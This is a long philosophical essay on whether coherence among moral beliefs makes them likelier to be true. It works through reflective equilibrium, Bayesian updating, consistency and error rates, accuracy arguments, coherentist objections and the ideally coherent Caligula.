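# Whether coherence among moral beliefs makes them more likely to be true

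## What does it mean to say that coherence makes moral beliefs more likely to be true?

People often defend a moral view by arguing that it fits with their other beliefs, and attack other views for not fitting. Philosophers have turned this habit into a method of moral inquiry and have built theories of justification on it. Whether this method leads to the truth is a further question, and a hard one for anyone who thinks that moral truth does not depend on human opinion, because coherence is a relation among beliefs and does not by itself show that they match anything outside them.

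Take Maya, who believes four things:

- It is wrong to eat meat if producing it caused an animal serious pain and there was something else to eat.
- Producing pork causes pigs serious pain.
- Maya always has something else to eat.
- There is nothing wrong with Maya's eating pork.

These cannot all be true. At least one is false, whatever pigs are like and whatever morality turns out to require.

Suppose Maya drops the general principle. She now thinks that eating pork is fine, that eating dogs is wrong, and that hurting animals for fun is wrong. These beliefs don't contradict each other, but none of them explains why pigs and dogs should be treated differently, and the belief about hurting animals for fun has no bearing on the other two.

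Or suppose she keeps the principle and gives up pork. She also condemns eating dogs, because she believes that producing dog meat causes dogs serious pain. The same principle, together with some facts about farming, now explains both verdicts, and the verdicts give her some reason to trust the principle.

Maya could have made her beliefs coherent in a different way. Perhaps companionship matters, and people owe dogs a loyalty they don't owe pigs because they have taken dogs into their homes. This outlook also explains why it is wrong to eat dogs, but it allows her to eat bacon. Both outlooks are coherent and available to her, yet they conflict over whether she may eat pigs.

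A set of beliefs is consistent if its members can all be true together. In the strict sense given in Worsnip's *Coherence*, beliefs are inconsistent if deductive logic alone rules out that they are all true. A set is coherent if it is consistent and its members also support or explain one another. Coherence comes in degrees, whereas consistency is all or nothing. Roche's *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* gives an example of a set that is consistent but not coherent: this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday.

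Philosophers disagree about what the support consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the main proposals. A. C. Ewing (1934) required every belief in the set to follow logically from the others. Almost no one's beliefs meet that standard. Maya's tidy anti-pork outlook does not, since her principle does not follow from two verdicts and some facts about farms. C. I. Lewis (1946) required only that the rest of the set make each belief more probable. Laurence BonJour (1985) listed several marks of coherence, including the number and strength of the inferential connections between beliefs. He considered a system less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or contains anomalies that it cannot explain. Maya's second set does badly on both of these last counts because it draws an unexplained line between pigs and dogs.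 BonJour gave no rule for weighing one mark against another, so it may be unclear which of two systems is more coherent overall. Later writers have tried to solve this problem with coherence measures, which are formulas that compute a single degree of coherence from probabilities.

Many writers on probability use "incoherence" for degrees of confidence that break the laws of probability. For example, someone who is 70 per cent confident that eating pork is wrong and 40 per cent confident that it is not has broken those laws, since the two figures should add up to 100. "Probabilistic inconsistency" is the safer label, because degrees of confidence can obey every law of probability even when the beliefs have nothing to do with one another.

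### Reflective equilibrium

The standard method for making moral beliefs cohere comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls adapted it from Nelson Goodman's account of logic, in which people adjust rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept to fit each other. In the moral version, a person starts from considered judgments, which are judgments made calmly, with adequate information and no personal stake in the answer. She then looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she may revise either one. When her judgments, principles and background beliefs fit together, she has reached reflective equilibrium, which is also the name of the method.

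The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow form from a wide one. Narrow equilibrium fits principles to a person's initial judgments with only minor adjustments. Wide equilibrium, which Rawls and most of his successors favour, also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from other fields, such as psychology or the metaphysics of persons. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide form, added that these background theories must draw some of their support from judgments other than those supporting the moral principles. Otherwise a single conviction could be counted twice, once as a judgment and once as part of a theory, and the theory would add no independent support.

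Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) give an example in *Reflective Equilibrium*. Oona wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward, that people's economic choices should be respected, and that taxes should provide everyone with a good life. She also thinks that the American economic system is unjust, but she sets this belief aside because she suspects that it comes from envy. She then compares two principles. The first, roughly utilitarian, tells society to maximise total well-being. It fits her views on taxation but clashes with her belief that hard work creates desert. She could resolve the clash by giving up desert altogether, since she believes that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. The second principle, close to Rawls's own, calls for fair access to social advantage under rules that benefit the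 worst-off most. It lets her keep something like desert if she accepts that taxes should provide everyone with only education and health care. Oona chooses the Rawlsian principle because she trusts her ethics more than her metaphysics.

By the end she has changed both her judgments and the wording of her principle. Someone with the same starting beliefs but more confidence in determinism could have stopped at the utilitarian system, which Kauppinen and Hirvelä also describe as coherent. The method leaves many such choices open. They count eight two-way decisions about how to specify it, which give 256 versions.

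### Why realists need an argument

Coherence figures in two theories that are easy to confuse. A coherence theory of justification holds that beliefs are justified by cohering with other beliefs. A coherence theory of truth holds that a claim's truth consists in its fitting with a certain body of claims, such as those people would believe at the end of inquiry. Most modern defenders of the first theory reject the second or do without it.

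Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that because coherence is the test of truth, truth must consist in coherence. If truth were instead a match with independent facts, he reasoned, even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match them, and coherence would then be no test at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* reports Nicholas Rescher's reply that this argument works only if the test has to be infallible. A good but fallible test can sometimes give the wrong result. Rescher's reply allows a position between Blanshard's theory and scepticism about coherence, but anyone who holds it still has to show that coherence is a good test.

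In ethics that burden falls on moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or would believe on reflection. Constructivists can avoid most of it. According to PhilPapers' *Moral constructivism*, constructivism in metaethics holds that for a moral judgment to be correct is for it to result from a suitable procedure, normally some form of correct practical reasoning. Sharon Street, one of its best-known defenders, holds that the truth of a normative claim consists in its "being entailed from within the practical point of view" (quoted by Schwartz and Velasco (2019), who criticise it). Constructivists disagree about the procedure, and some use Kant's categorical imperative or a hypothetical contract. For those who choose reflective equilibrium, a completed equilibrium determines what the moral facts are, so it makes no sense to ask whether it matches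 them.

Even they face a small gap, because Maya's beliefs today may cohere rather well and still differ from the ones she would hold after full reflection. But the gap exists only because her reflection is unfinished, and the obvious way to close it is to reflect more.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä object to the constructivist's solution because the wrongness of torture does not seem to depend on anyone's beliefs, and because torture could be wrong for one person and not for another if coherent beliefs determine moral truth. Rawls was willing to set moral truth aside while he studied the moral conceptions that people hold. Realists such as David Brink go further and treat the method's results as evidence about an independent moral reality. They need not claim that the method always succeeds, since, as Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath have pointed out, a realist about any subject should expect no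 method to guarantee the truth about it. But evidence for a claim has to make it more likely to be true, and it is not obvious that coherence does this.

### Three claims about probability

The idea that coherence makes beliefs more likely to be true can be spelled out in at least three ways, which Roche takes care to separate:

- High probability: a coherent set of beliefs is probably true.
- Raised probability: learning that a set of beliefs is coherent makes its truth more probable than before.
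- Greater probability: a more coherent set is more probable than a less coherent one, all else equal.

Coherence can raise the probability of a set of moral beliefs without making the set likely to be true. If the discovery that Maya's outlook is coherent raised its probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the outlook would still almost certainly be false. Coherence might also raise the probability of every set that has it without raising it more for the more coherent sets. In the debate over whether coherence is truth-conducive, the greater-probability claim has had most of the recent attention. Roche uses "truth-conducive" for the raised-probability claim, the only one of the three that he defends.

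The qualifier "all else equal" is needed because a fair comparison between two sets of beliefs has to hold some things fixed, such as how much the sets assert and how good their sources are. When Maya adds a principle to a pair of verdicts, she may make her beliefs more coherent, but she also adds another belief that could be false. Adding a belief to a set can never by itself raise the probability that every belief in it is true.

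It also matters that these claims are about beliefs. A novelist can make a plot coherent without making its events any more likely to have happened. Roche therefore limits his thesis to the coherence of sets of beliefs and makes no claim about propositions that nobody believes. If the coherence of Maya's outlook makes her beliefs more likely to be true, it is because the fact that she came to hold them may itself be evidence.

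### Weighing a belief as evidence

Probability theory offers a simple way to weigh such evidence. Let A be the claim that it is wrong to eat pork when there is other food. Before the new evidence comes in, Maya is 20 per cent confident in A, which is her prior probability. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so her prior odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

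Her friend Ben, who has thought about the matter, now tells her that he believes A. How much this should move her depends on how much likelier Ben is to believe A if it is true than if it is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. For a medical test it is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for updating in this form:

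new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that Ben would believe A with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. His likelihood ratio is 2, so his belief raises Maya's odds on A from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of one third. A belief or report with a likelihood ratio above one has initial credibility, meaning that it supports its own content regardless of whether it agrees with other beliefs or reports.

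Then Chloe says that she believes A too, and the same two figures hold for her. If Maya may multiply by 2 again, her odds become 1 to 1 and her probability 50 per cent. She may do so if the two reports are conditionally independent, which means that once it is settled whether A is true, Ben's report tells her nothing further about whether Chloe will make hers. Writing E₁ for Ben's report and E₂ for Chloe's, the condition has two parts:

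P(E₂ | E₁ and A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁ and not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

If Chloe repeats whatever Ben says, the condition isn't met. She would have agreed with him whether A was true or false, so her report contributes a factor of 1, and Maya's confidence in A should stay at one third.

Conditionally independent reports can still be relevant to each other. Before Ben speaks, Maya should think it 36 per cent likely that Chloe believes A. After he speaks, she should raise that to 40 per cent, because his report makes A more probable and Chloe is more likely to believe A if it is true. Conditional independence rules out only connections between the two reports that don't depend on whether A is true.

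Agreement on a single claim is the simplest case of coherence. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who independently tell the same story, and the comparison extends to one person's judgments. Maya's judgments about pigs and dogs can be treated like reports from two witnesses to related facts, if it makes sense to assign likelihood ratios to moral judgments.

### What a probability can mean for a moral claim

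Coherence may be unable to raise the probability of a basic moral claim, such as that it is wrong to cause serious pain for no good reason. Maya's verdict on pork depends partly on how farmers treat pigs, which could be different, but a basic moral claim does not depend on contingent facts of this kind. Most philosophers think that such a claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false. It therefore has no chance of being otherwise, unlike a coin toss, which could come up heads or tails. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* discusses several readings of "probability" on which such claims seem unable to have a probability between 0 and 1. These include physical or metaphysical chance, and also frequency, since a timeless claim is not true on some occasions and false on others. Kauppinen and Hirvelä raise the same problem for Lewis's account of coherence, because if a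 moral truth already has probability 1, no other belief can make it more probable.

The solution is to read probability as a degree of confidence. The trillionth digit of pi is a matter of necessity, yet someone who has not looked it up may reasonably be 10 per cent confident that it is a seven. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä observe in reply to their own worry, what is in fact necessary need not be necessary from a person's perspective. Moral claims can then support one another in Lewis's sense. In Sepielli's example, pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill others. One ground for condemning the push is the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more probable that one ought to push, though not certain, because there may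 be other grounds for condemning the push.

The probability of a moral belief can't simply be how sure a person feels, because then a fanatic could make his creed more probable by believing it more strongly. *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (Sepielli 2017) uses an example from Elizabeth Harman, in which a father will not teach his daughter to drive because he suspects that it conflicts with the proper role of women. He has substantial confidence in that idea, but the probability that matters, which Sepielli calls epistemic, is about zero. In a moral likelihood ratio, then, Maya should read "if A is false" as a supposition that A turns out to be false, not as a description of a possible world in which pointless cruelty is fine. She then asks how confident she should be, on that supposition, that Ben would believe A anyway.

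It is less clear what makes one such degree of confidence reasonable and another unreasonable. For a coin toss, a reasonable degree of confidence leaves out facts that nobody can know in advance, such as how the coin will land. But if people can know basic moral truths by reflection alone, those truths all seem equally accessible, and Sepielli concedes that it is not obvious which of them to leave out. He suspects that the answer depends on how people acquire moral knowledge, some of which may be harder to get than the rest. Realists need an account of how moral judgments come about anyway, because without one they cannot say how likely people would be to make a judgment if its content were false.

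The raised-probability claim faces a last complication. Standard Bayesian theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, requires anyone who has a degree of confidence in a logical truth to be certain of it. Whether Maya's beliefs contradict one another is a matter of logic. If she knows what she believes and her beliefs are consistent, she must already be certain of that under the theory, so she cannot discover it and become more confident as a result. Real people do make such discoveries. Ian Hacking and others have proposed relaxing the requirement, and Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, replaces it with rules on which confidence in a logical truth depends on the reasoning a person has done. Roche's set-up avoids the difficulty by taking an outside observer's view. The background information includes only that the person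 holds one particular belief, so the observer can learn that the whole system is coherent and ask how this changes the probability of that belief.

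## What is gained by removing contradictions?

Maya's first four beliefs could not all be true, so she could know she had made a mistake before she settled anything about pigs or morality. Being able to detect errors this way is the strongest reason to think that consistency helps people reach the truth. In many subjects, people find errors by checking opinions against known answers. Ethics has no agreed list of answers, but Demaree-Cotton observes in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014) that inconsistency reveals some moral errors without one. True beliefs also never contradict one another, so a wholly true moral outlook must be consistent.

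### Which belief to give up

The contradiction doesn't show Maya which of her beliefs is false. Worsnip explains that most theorists think the requirement to avoid such contradictions doesn't favor revising one belief over another, because revising any one of them removes the contradiction.

Assume Maya has something else to eat. That leaves the principle about causing pain, the belief that producing pork causes pigs serious pain, and the verdict that she may eat pork. Dropping any one of these would make her consistent. Suppose the verdict is false and the other two beliefs are true. If she drops the verdict, both of her remaining beliefs are true, but if she drops either of the others, only one is.

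Choosing blindly would not help her on average. She would have one chance in three of ending up with two truths out of two, and two chances in three of ending up with one out of two. The share of her beliefs that she could expect to be true is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

which is the share she started with. The same holds for a set of any size. Dropping a belief at random leaves the expected share of truths where it was, so Maya gains only if she is better than chance at finding the false one.

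People often go further and adopt the opposite of the belief they give up. If Maya reverses her false belief, all three of her beliefs are true, but if she reverses a true one, only one is. If she chooses which belief to reverse at random, she can expect 1.67 true beliefs, fewer than the two she had before she removed the contradiction. To expect more than two, she has to pick the false belief more than half the time.

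She therefore needs something besides logic to choose among the beliefs. Nicholas Rescher's theory of how to choose among conflicting claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on coherentism, allows for this. He starts with truth-candidates, claims that have something in their favour. He then finds every consistent selection from them that would become inconsistent if any other candidate were added, and chooses the most plausible selection. Logic gives Maya three such selections, each a pair of beliefs. To choose a pair, she has to look at where the beliefs came from. If she has good scientific evidence that pigs suffer, she should probably keep that belief. She may also suspect that she accepts the verdict because she likes bacon, much as Oona suspected that envy explained her view of the American economy.

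### When an inconsistent set is worth keeping

Maya could also suspend judgment on every claim involved in the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an argument that this is sometimes better. Suppose a true belief earns R points, a false belief loses W points, and having no opinion scores zero. Suppose also that W is larger than R, so believing a falsehood is worse than believing a truth is good. Someone who believes two incompatible claims scores R − W if one of them is true and −2W if neither is. Both totals are below zero, so she would have done better to suspend judgment on both claims, whatever the truth is. Decision theorists call an option dominated when some alternative beats it in every possible case, as suspending judgment does here.

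The argument weakens as the set of inconsistent beliefs grows. Three jointly inconsistent beliefs can include two truths and one falsehood, for a total of 2R − W. If a falsehood is one and a half times as bad as a truth is good, that total is positive, and giving up all three beliefs could leave Maya worse off. With n jointly inconsistent beliefs, the best possible total is (n − 1)R − W. For example, someone who believes of each ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery with one winner that it will lose has 999 true beliefs and one false one. Suspending judgment on all the tickets is sure to do better only if a falsehood is more than 999 times as bad as a truth is good.

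A thoughtful person's moral beliefs may be in the same position. Suppose Maya has 500 carefully considered moral beliefs and also believes, out of modesty, that at least one of them is false. Her 501 beliefs cannot all be true. But if she gave up all 500, she would lose hundreds of probable truths, and if she dropped one at random, she would most likely lose a truth. She could restore consistency by giving up the belief that at least one of them is false, but that may be the best supported belief she has. Cases like this are one reason philosophers dispute whether inconsistent beliefs are always irrational. Maya still knows that at least one of her beliefs is false, though she has no good way to correct the error yet.

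### How much error wavering implies

People also contradict themselves over time, answering a question one way and then the opposite way a week later. On a realist view, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, so how often people reverse themselves sets a minimum on how often they are wrong.

Suppose that a judge, human or machine, answers a set of yes-or-no moral questions twice. Each question has one correct answer, which stays the same. Let f be the share of these pairs in which the judge gives opposite answers. In each such pair exactly one of the two answers is wrong. In every other pair the judge is either right twice or wrong twice. If w is the share of all pairs in which both answers are wrong, then

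error rate = f/2 + w

Since w can be anything from 0 to 1 − f, the error rate must lie between f/2 and 1 − f/2.

A judge who gives opposite answers in 20 per cent of pairs is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, because one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, and could be wrong as much as 90 per cent of the time. A judge who is always consistent could have any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent. One who always reverses her answer is wrong exactly half the time, so inconsistency alone can never establish a minimum error rate above 50 per cent. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, similarly argues that experiments in which people's moral intuitions shift with the wording or order of the cases cannot by themselves show that intuitions are right less than half the time.

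Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often people reverse their moral judgments. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could save five lives by causing one death, and asked whether the agent should do it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Six to eight days later the same people judged the same dilemmas, with the characters' names changed to make them harder to recognise. On average, 14 per cent of the ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, and the figure for individual dilemmas ranged from 8 to 20 per cent. If these questions have correct answers, one verdict in each reversed pair was wrong, so at least 7 per cent of all the verdicts were wrong.

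Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. One of their two opposite verdicts would still be wrong, so the minimum would not fall, but there would be a reason to trust the later verdict over the earlier one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign of such changes. When they asked a third time, people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse again. Participants who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only about 19 per cent of the original reversals. A more serious worry is that some people answered carelessly, in which case the ratings exaggerate how much their real moral judgments change.

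Most experiments on framing, the effect of irrelevant differences in how a case is presented, show each version to a different group. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options by either their good or their bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lives lost. In the experiments with separate groups, judgments differed between the two descriptions by an average of half a standard deviation, or 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

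These figures do not directly give the share of people whose judgments waver. Demaree-Cotton tried to estimate that share by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In one of her examples, from an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the participants who read about a lie to a stranger and then a lie to a friend, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the stories in the opposite order. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22 per cent of people would have judged differently if the order had changed.

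But 22 per cent is only the smallest share that fits the results, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If 34 per cent of people would condemn the lie to the friend more strongly only in the first order, and 12 per cent only in the second, the results would be the same even though the order changed the judgments of 46 per cent. McDonald and colleagues likewise object that a difference between groups does not measure the chance that the framing determined a given person's judgment. To measure that, researchers have to ask the same people twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did so for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

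Averaging over many studies, Demaree-Cotton found that about 80 per cent of judgments would have stayed the same if the question had been framed the other way, and she described the judgments overall as roughly 80 per cent reliable. Andow replies that this confuses reliability with consistency, since people can give the same wrong answer every time. Even if exactly 20 per cent of judgments would have changed, the error rate could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

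All these calculations assume that the two versions pose the same moral question. Demaree-Cotton doubts this for experiments that replace "Jim" with "you" as the person who must act, because readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, so both verdicts could be correct. The assumption is safer when only the method of asking changes. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies in which people's ranking of two actions could reverse depending on how the experimenters asked for their judgment.

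### Degrees of confidence

A mathematical result appears to make a stronger case for probabilistic consistency. If someone's degrees of confidence break the laws of probability, there is another set of degrees of confidence that would be more accurate whatever the truth is.

Suppose Maya is 70 per cent confident that eating pork is wrong and 50 per cent confident that it is not, so her confidence levels add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Her accuracy can be scored by counting a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, squaring the distance between each confidence level and the truth, and adding the squares. A lower total means she is more accurate.

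If eating pork is wrong: (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34

If it is not wrong: (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.74

If she subtracts half the surplus from each figure, she gets 0.6 and 0.4. Her error then falls to 0.32 if eating pork is wrong and to 0.72 if it is not, so she becomes more accurate either way without learning anything new about pigs or morality.

Geometry explains why. Maya's two figures are the coordinates of a point on a graph. All the pairs that add up to 1 lie on a straight line, with the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), at its ends. A perpendicular from Maya's point meets this line at (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from her point to either end equals the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to that end plus the squared length of the perpendicular, which is 0.02. Moving to (0.6, 0.4) therefore reduces her squared distance from the truth by 0.02 in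 either case.

Bruno de Finetti proved that the same thing happens with any finite number of claims. He imagined a game in which a player receives a dollar, assigns numbers to some claims and then pays a penalty based on their squared error. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) gives the example of a player who assigns 0.6 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation. Assigning 0.7 and 0.3 instead would have saved her a penny whether the claim was true or false.

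Critics of betting arguments for coherence had objected that a sure loss of money has no bearing on whether a person's beliefs are true. Joyce answers with an argument based on accuracy instead. He treats a degree of confidence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is better the closer it is to that value. Joyce sets out six conditions that he thinks any reasonable measure of inaccuracy must meet. He proves that if a measure meets them, any degrees of confidence that break the laws of probability can be replaced by ones that obey those laws and are more accurate in every possible case.

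The advantage depends heavily on how error is measured. If Maya adds up the plain distances without squaring them, her original figures have a total error of 0.8 if eating pork is wrong and 1.2 if it is not. Figures of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same totals, so the advantage disappears. Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of Joyce's six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them.

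Later versions of the theorem instead require the measure to be strictly proper, meaning that anyone whose confidence obeys the laws of probability expects her own figures to score better than any others. Plain distance fails this test, because someone who is 70 per cent confident would expect a better score from pretending to be certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, the theorem holds for every strictly proper measure on which small changes in confidence make only small changes in the score. Probabilistically consistent sets also have no dominating alternative on these measures.

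Dominance arguments of this kind assume that a person's confidence does not affect the truth of the claims she is considering. The survey describes a mind-reader who makes a claim true or false depending on how confident a person is in it, so that the person does best by breaking the laws of probability. Moral realists can set such cases aside for basic moral claims, which they hold to be true or false whatever anyone thinks.

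But the theorem guarantees only that some consistent replacement is better. It does not follow that every one is:

| Confidence that eating pork is wrong | Confidence that it is not | Error if it is wrong | Error if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.805 |

If Maya moves to 0.95 and 0.05, she obeys the laws of probability, but her error more than doubles if eating pork turns out to be fine. A consistent pair is certain to have a lower error than her original figures only if its first figure is between about 0.588 and 0.608. She can guarantee a reduction of at most 0.02, whereas confidence in the wrong answer can increase her error by more than 1.

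Maya may have reason not to choose a replacement even if it is sure to be better. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and who is 0.7 confident of heads but, inconsistently, 0.6 confident of tails. Measured by squared error, every pair that dominates hers changes the 0.7 for heads, and so fits her evidence about heads less well. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have defended the dominance argument against this objection, but the example also matters for how to remove an inconsistency. Suppose that Maya has good grounds for her 0.7 and none for her 0.5. She should keep the 0.7 and lower the other figure to 0.3, although she then risks a larger error than before. If 0.7 is the right degree of confidence, her expected error is 0.46 with her original figures, 0.44 with 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.42 with 0.7 and 0.3.

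### After the contradiction is gone

For a realist, a contradiction is evidence of error, and removing the contradiction removes that evidence even if the error remains. If Maya drops a true principle because she wants to keep eating bacon, she loses a true belief and keeps her false verdict. She also loses the contradiction that might have made her reconsider. She would do well to remember the contradiction and how she got rid of it.

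A person can also stop wavering between answers without becoming more accurate. A judge who has an 80 per cent chance of answering a moral question correctly each time she considers it, independently of her earlier answers, will give opposite answers 32 per cent of the time when she considers it twice. A judge with only a 20 per cent chance of being right will waver just as often. If each sticks to her first answer, neither will waver again, but their error rates will stay at 20 and 80 per cent.

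Suppose instead that each judge considers the question three times and goes with the majority. Both will now waver less, but the better judge will be right about 90 per cent of the time and the worse judge about 10 per cent. Taking the majority makes the better judge more accurate and the worse judge less accurate, and nobody could tell from the wavering alone which judge was which.

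## How could a fully coherent moral outlook be false?

Maya could remove every contradiction from her moral beliefs, find principles that explain all her verdicts, and still be wrong about pigs. The isolation objection and the alternative systems objection are two arguments that coherence does not protect her from this error. Philosophers first raised both against theories of empirical knowledge (for example, knowledge of whether there is a book on the desk). Both are harder to answer in ethics, because it is less clear how moral facts could affect what anyone believes.

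### Isolation and rival systems

The isolation objection runs as follows:

1. How coherent a person's beliefs are depends only on how those beliefs are related to one another.
2. Whether the beliefs are true depends on something outside them.
3. Relations among beliefs are evidence about something outside them only if something connects it with what the person comes to believe.
4. Coherence by itself supplies no such connection.
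5. So coherence by itself is no evidence that the beliefs are true.

The third premise holds for evidence in general. A thermometer is evidence of the temperature because heat makes the liquid in it expand. A drawing of a thermometer is not evidence of the temperature, however neat its scale, because heat doesn't change what it shows. If Maya's outlook was just as likely to end up coherent whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio of its coherence is 1, and learning that it is coherent should not change her confidence in it.

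The alternative systems objection starts from the number of coherent outlooks there could be:

1. For any coherent moral outlook, there could be another that is equally coherent and incompatible with it.
2. If coherence alone settled how likely an outlook is to be true, equally coherent outlooks would be equally likely to be true.
3. Incompatible outlooks cannot both be true.
4. So coherence alone cannot make any outlook more likely to be true than false.

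Maya's two outlooks on eating pigs and dogs cannot both be true. If they are equally coherent and only coherence affects their probability, neither can have a probability above one half. With four equally coherent, mutually incompatible outlooks, the limit is one quarter.

An answer to one objection need not answer the other. If only one fully coherent outlook were possible, Maya would have no rivals to worry about, but she would still need a reason to think that it is true. Conversely, theories can have plenty of contact with the facts without one being clearly best. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, give an example from physics. Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory are rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, roughly the problem of why measurements have definite results. Each does better than the other by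 some standards, and physicists have found it hard to choose between them.

The objections also challenge different claims about probability. Suppose Maya knows that exactly one of ten complete moral outlooks is true and gives each the same chance. If she then finds contradictions in six of them, the probability of each of the other four rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Rivals can therefore prevent an outlook from being probably true even when passing a consistency test raises its probability. If the isolation objection succeeds, coherence beyond mere consistency does not raise an outlook's probability at all.

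### Beliefs that come from experience

Most coherentists have replied by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Rescher's truth-candidates, Lewis's "supposed facts asserted" and BonJour's "cognitively spontaneous beliefs" among these.

BonJour's version, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), is the most detailed. A belief is cognitively spontaneous if it occurs to a person without her choosing or inferring it. For example, Maya glances at her desk and finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. BonJour thought that she can justify this belief by reasoning that it is a spontaneous visual belief, that the light is good, and that such beliefs are usually true in good light. He did not think that its spontaneity alone justifies it.

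BonJour then required any system of empirical beliefs to treat a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs as reliable, so that the world could influence the system. Maya doesn't control which spontaneous beliefs she will have next, so a system that doesn't match the world should soon conflict with them. If she believes that her desk is bare when there is a book on it, she will keep finding herself believing that the book is there. BonJour argued that when a system meets the requirement and stays coherent over a long period, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world producing the spontaneous beliefs. This also helps with the problem of alternative systems, because a philosopher can invent any number of coherent stories, but few would stay coherent if the people who believed them kept making new observations.

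Critics doubt that a pure coherentist can say this, since pure coherentism holds that coherence with a person's other beliefs is all that justification requires. In *Epistemic Coherentism and the Isolation Objection*, Moser (1986) argues that replies to the objection either fail or depart from coherentism. Maya's belief about the book can illustrate why. If the belief counts in favour of its own truth because experience produced it, then it has initial credibility and coherence is not the only source of justification, which is weak foundationalism. If the belief counts only because Maya also believes that her eyes are reliable, its weight comes from another belief, and the isolation objection applies to the enlarged set.

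Delusions illustrate the second possibility. In *Coherentism and the Sensation Objection*, Rosenqvist (2013) mentions an asylum inmate who believes he is Napoleon and whose other false beliefs fit this one. Even if he trusts his eyes, he can conclude that a doctor he sees is one of his marshals in disguise. BonJour would have expected such explanations to accumulate and undermine the system's coherence in the long run, but he came to think that his coherence theory could not be saved, and by the end of the 1990s he had become a foundationalist.

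Rosenqvist also discusses a woman who has a throbbing pain in her head while all her beliefs support the claim that she has no headache. Pure coherentism seems to imply that she is justified in believing that she has none. Rosenqvist thinks a coherentist can answer this objection, and he keeps it separate from the question of truth. Even in a world where every coherent system happened to be true, it would be strange if the pain made no difference to what she should believe. Moser's version of the isolation objection is of this kind, since he complains that coherentists cut justification off from a person's total evidence. To answer both this complaint and the one about truth, a moral realist has to say what the evidence for moral beliefs is and why beliefs that fit it would tend to be true.

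### The ideally coherent Caligula

Philosophers often illustrate the problem with an ideally coherent Caligula, who is as cruel as the Roman emperor was said to be but fully consistent. The character comes from Gibbard (1999), *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of lectures by Christine Korsgaard. Korsgaard had argued that anyone who values anything must, to be consistent, value humanity in everyone. Gibbard's Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, and Gibbard sees no inconsistency in him. Sharon Street used the example in a 2009 paper on "ideally coherent eccentrics", who also include a man devoted to counting blades of grass.

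Stated as moral beliefs, Caligula's outlook might include the following:

- The suffering of other people is good, and more of it is better.
- Burning prisoners causes more suffering than drowning them.
- It is better to burn prisoners than to drown them.
- Pity distorts moral judgment, because it blinds people to the value of suffering.

The first two beliefs explain the third, and the third gives some support to the first. The fourth explains why nearly everyone else disagrees with him. He also isn't missing any facts about pain, since he needs to know a great deal about it to cause as much as he can. His outlook may be more coherent than Maya's by the criteria BonJour listed.

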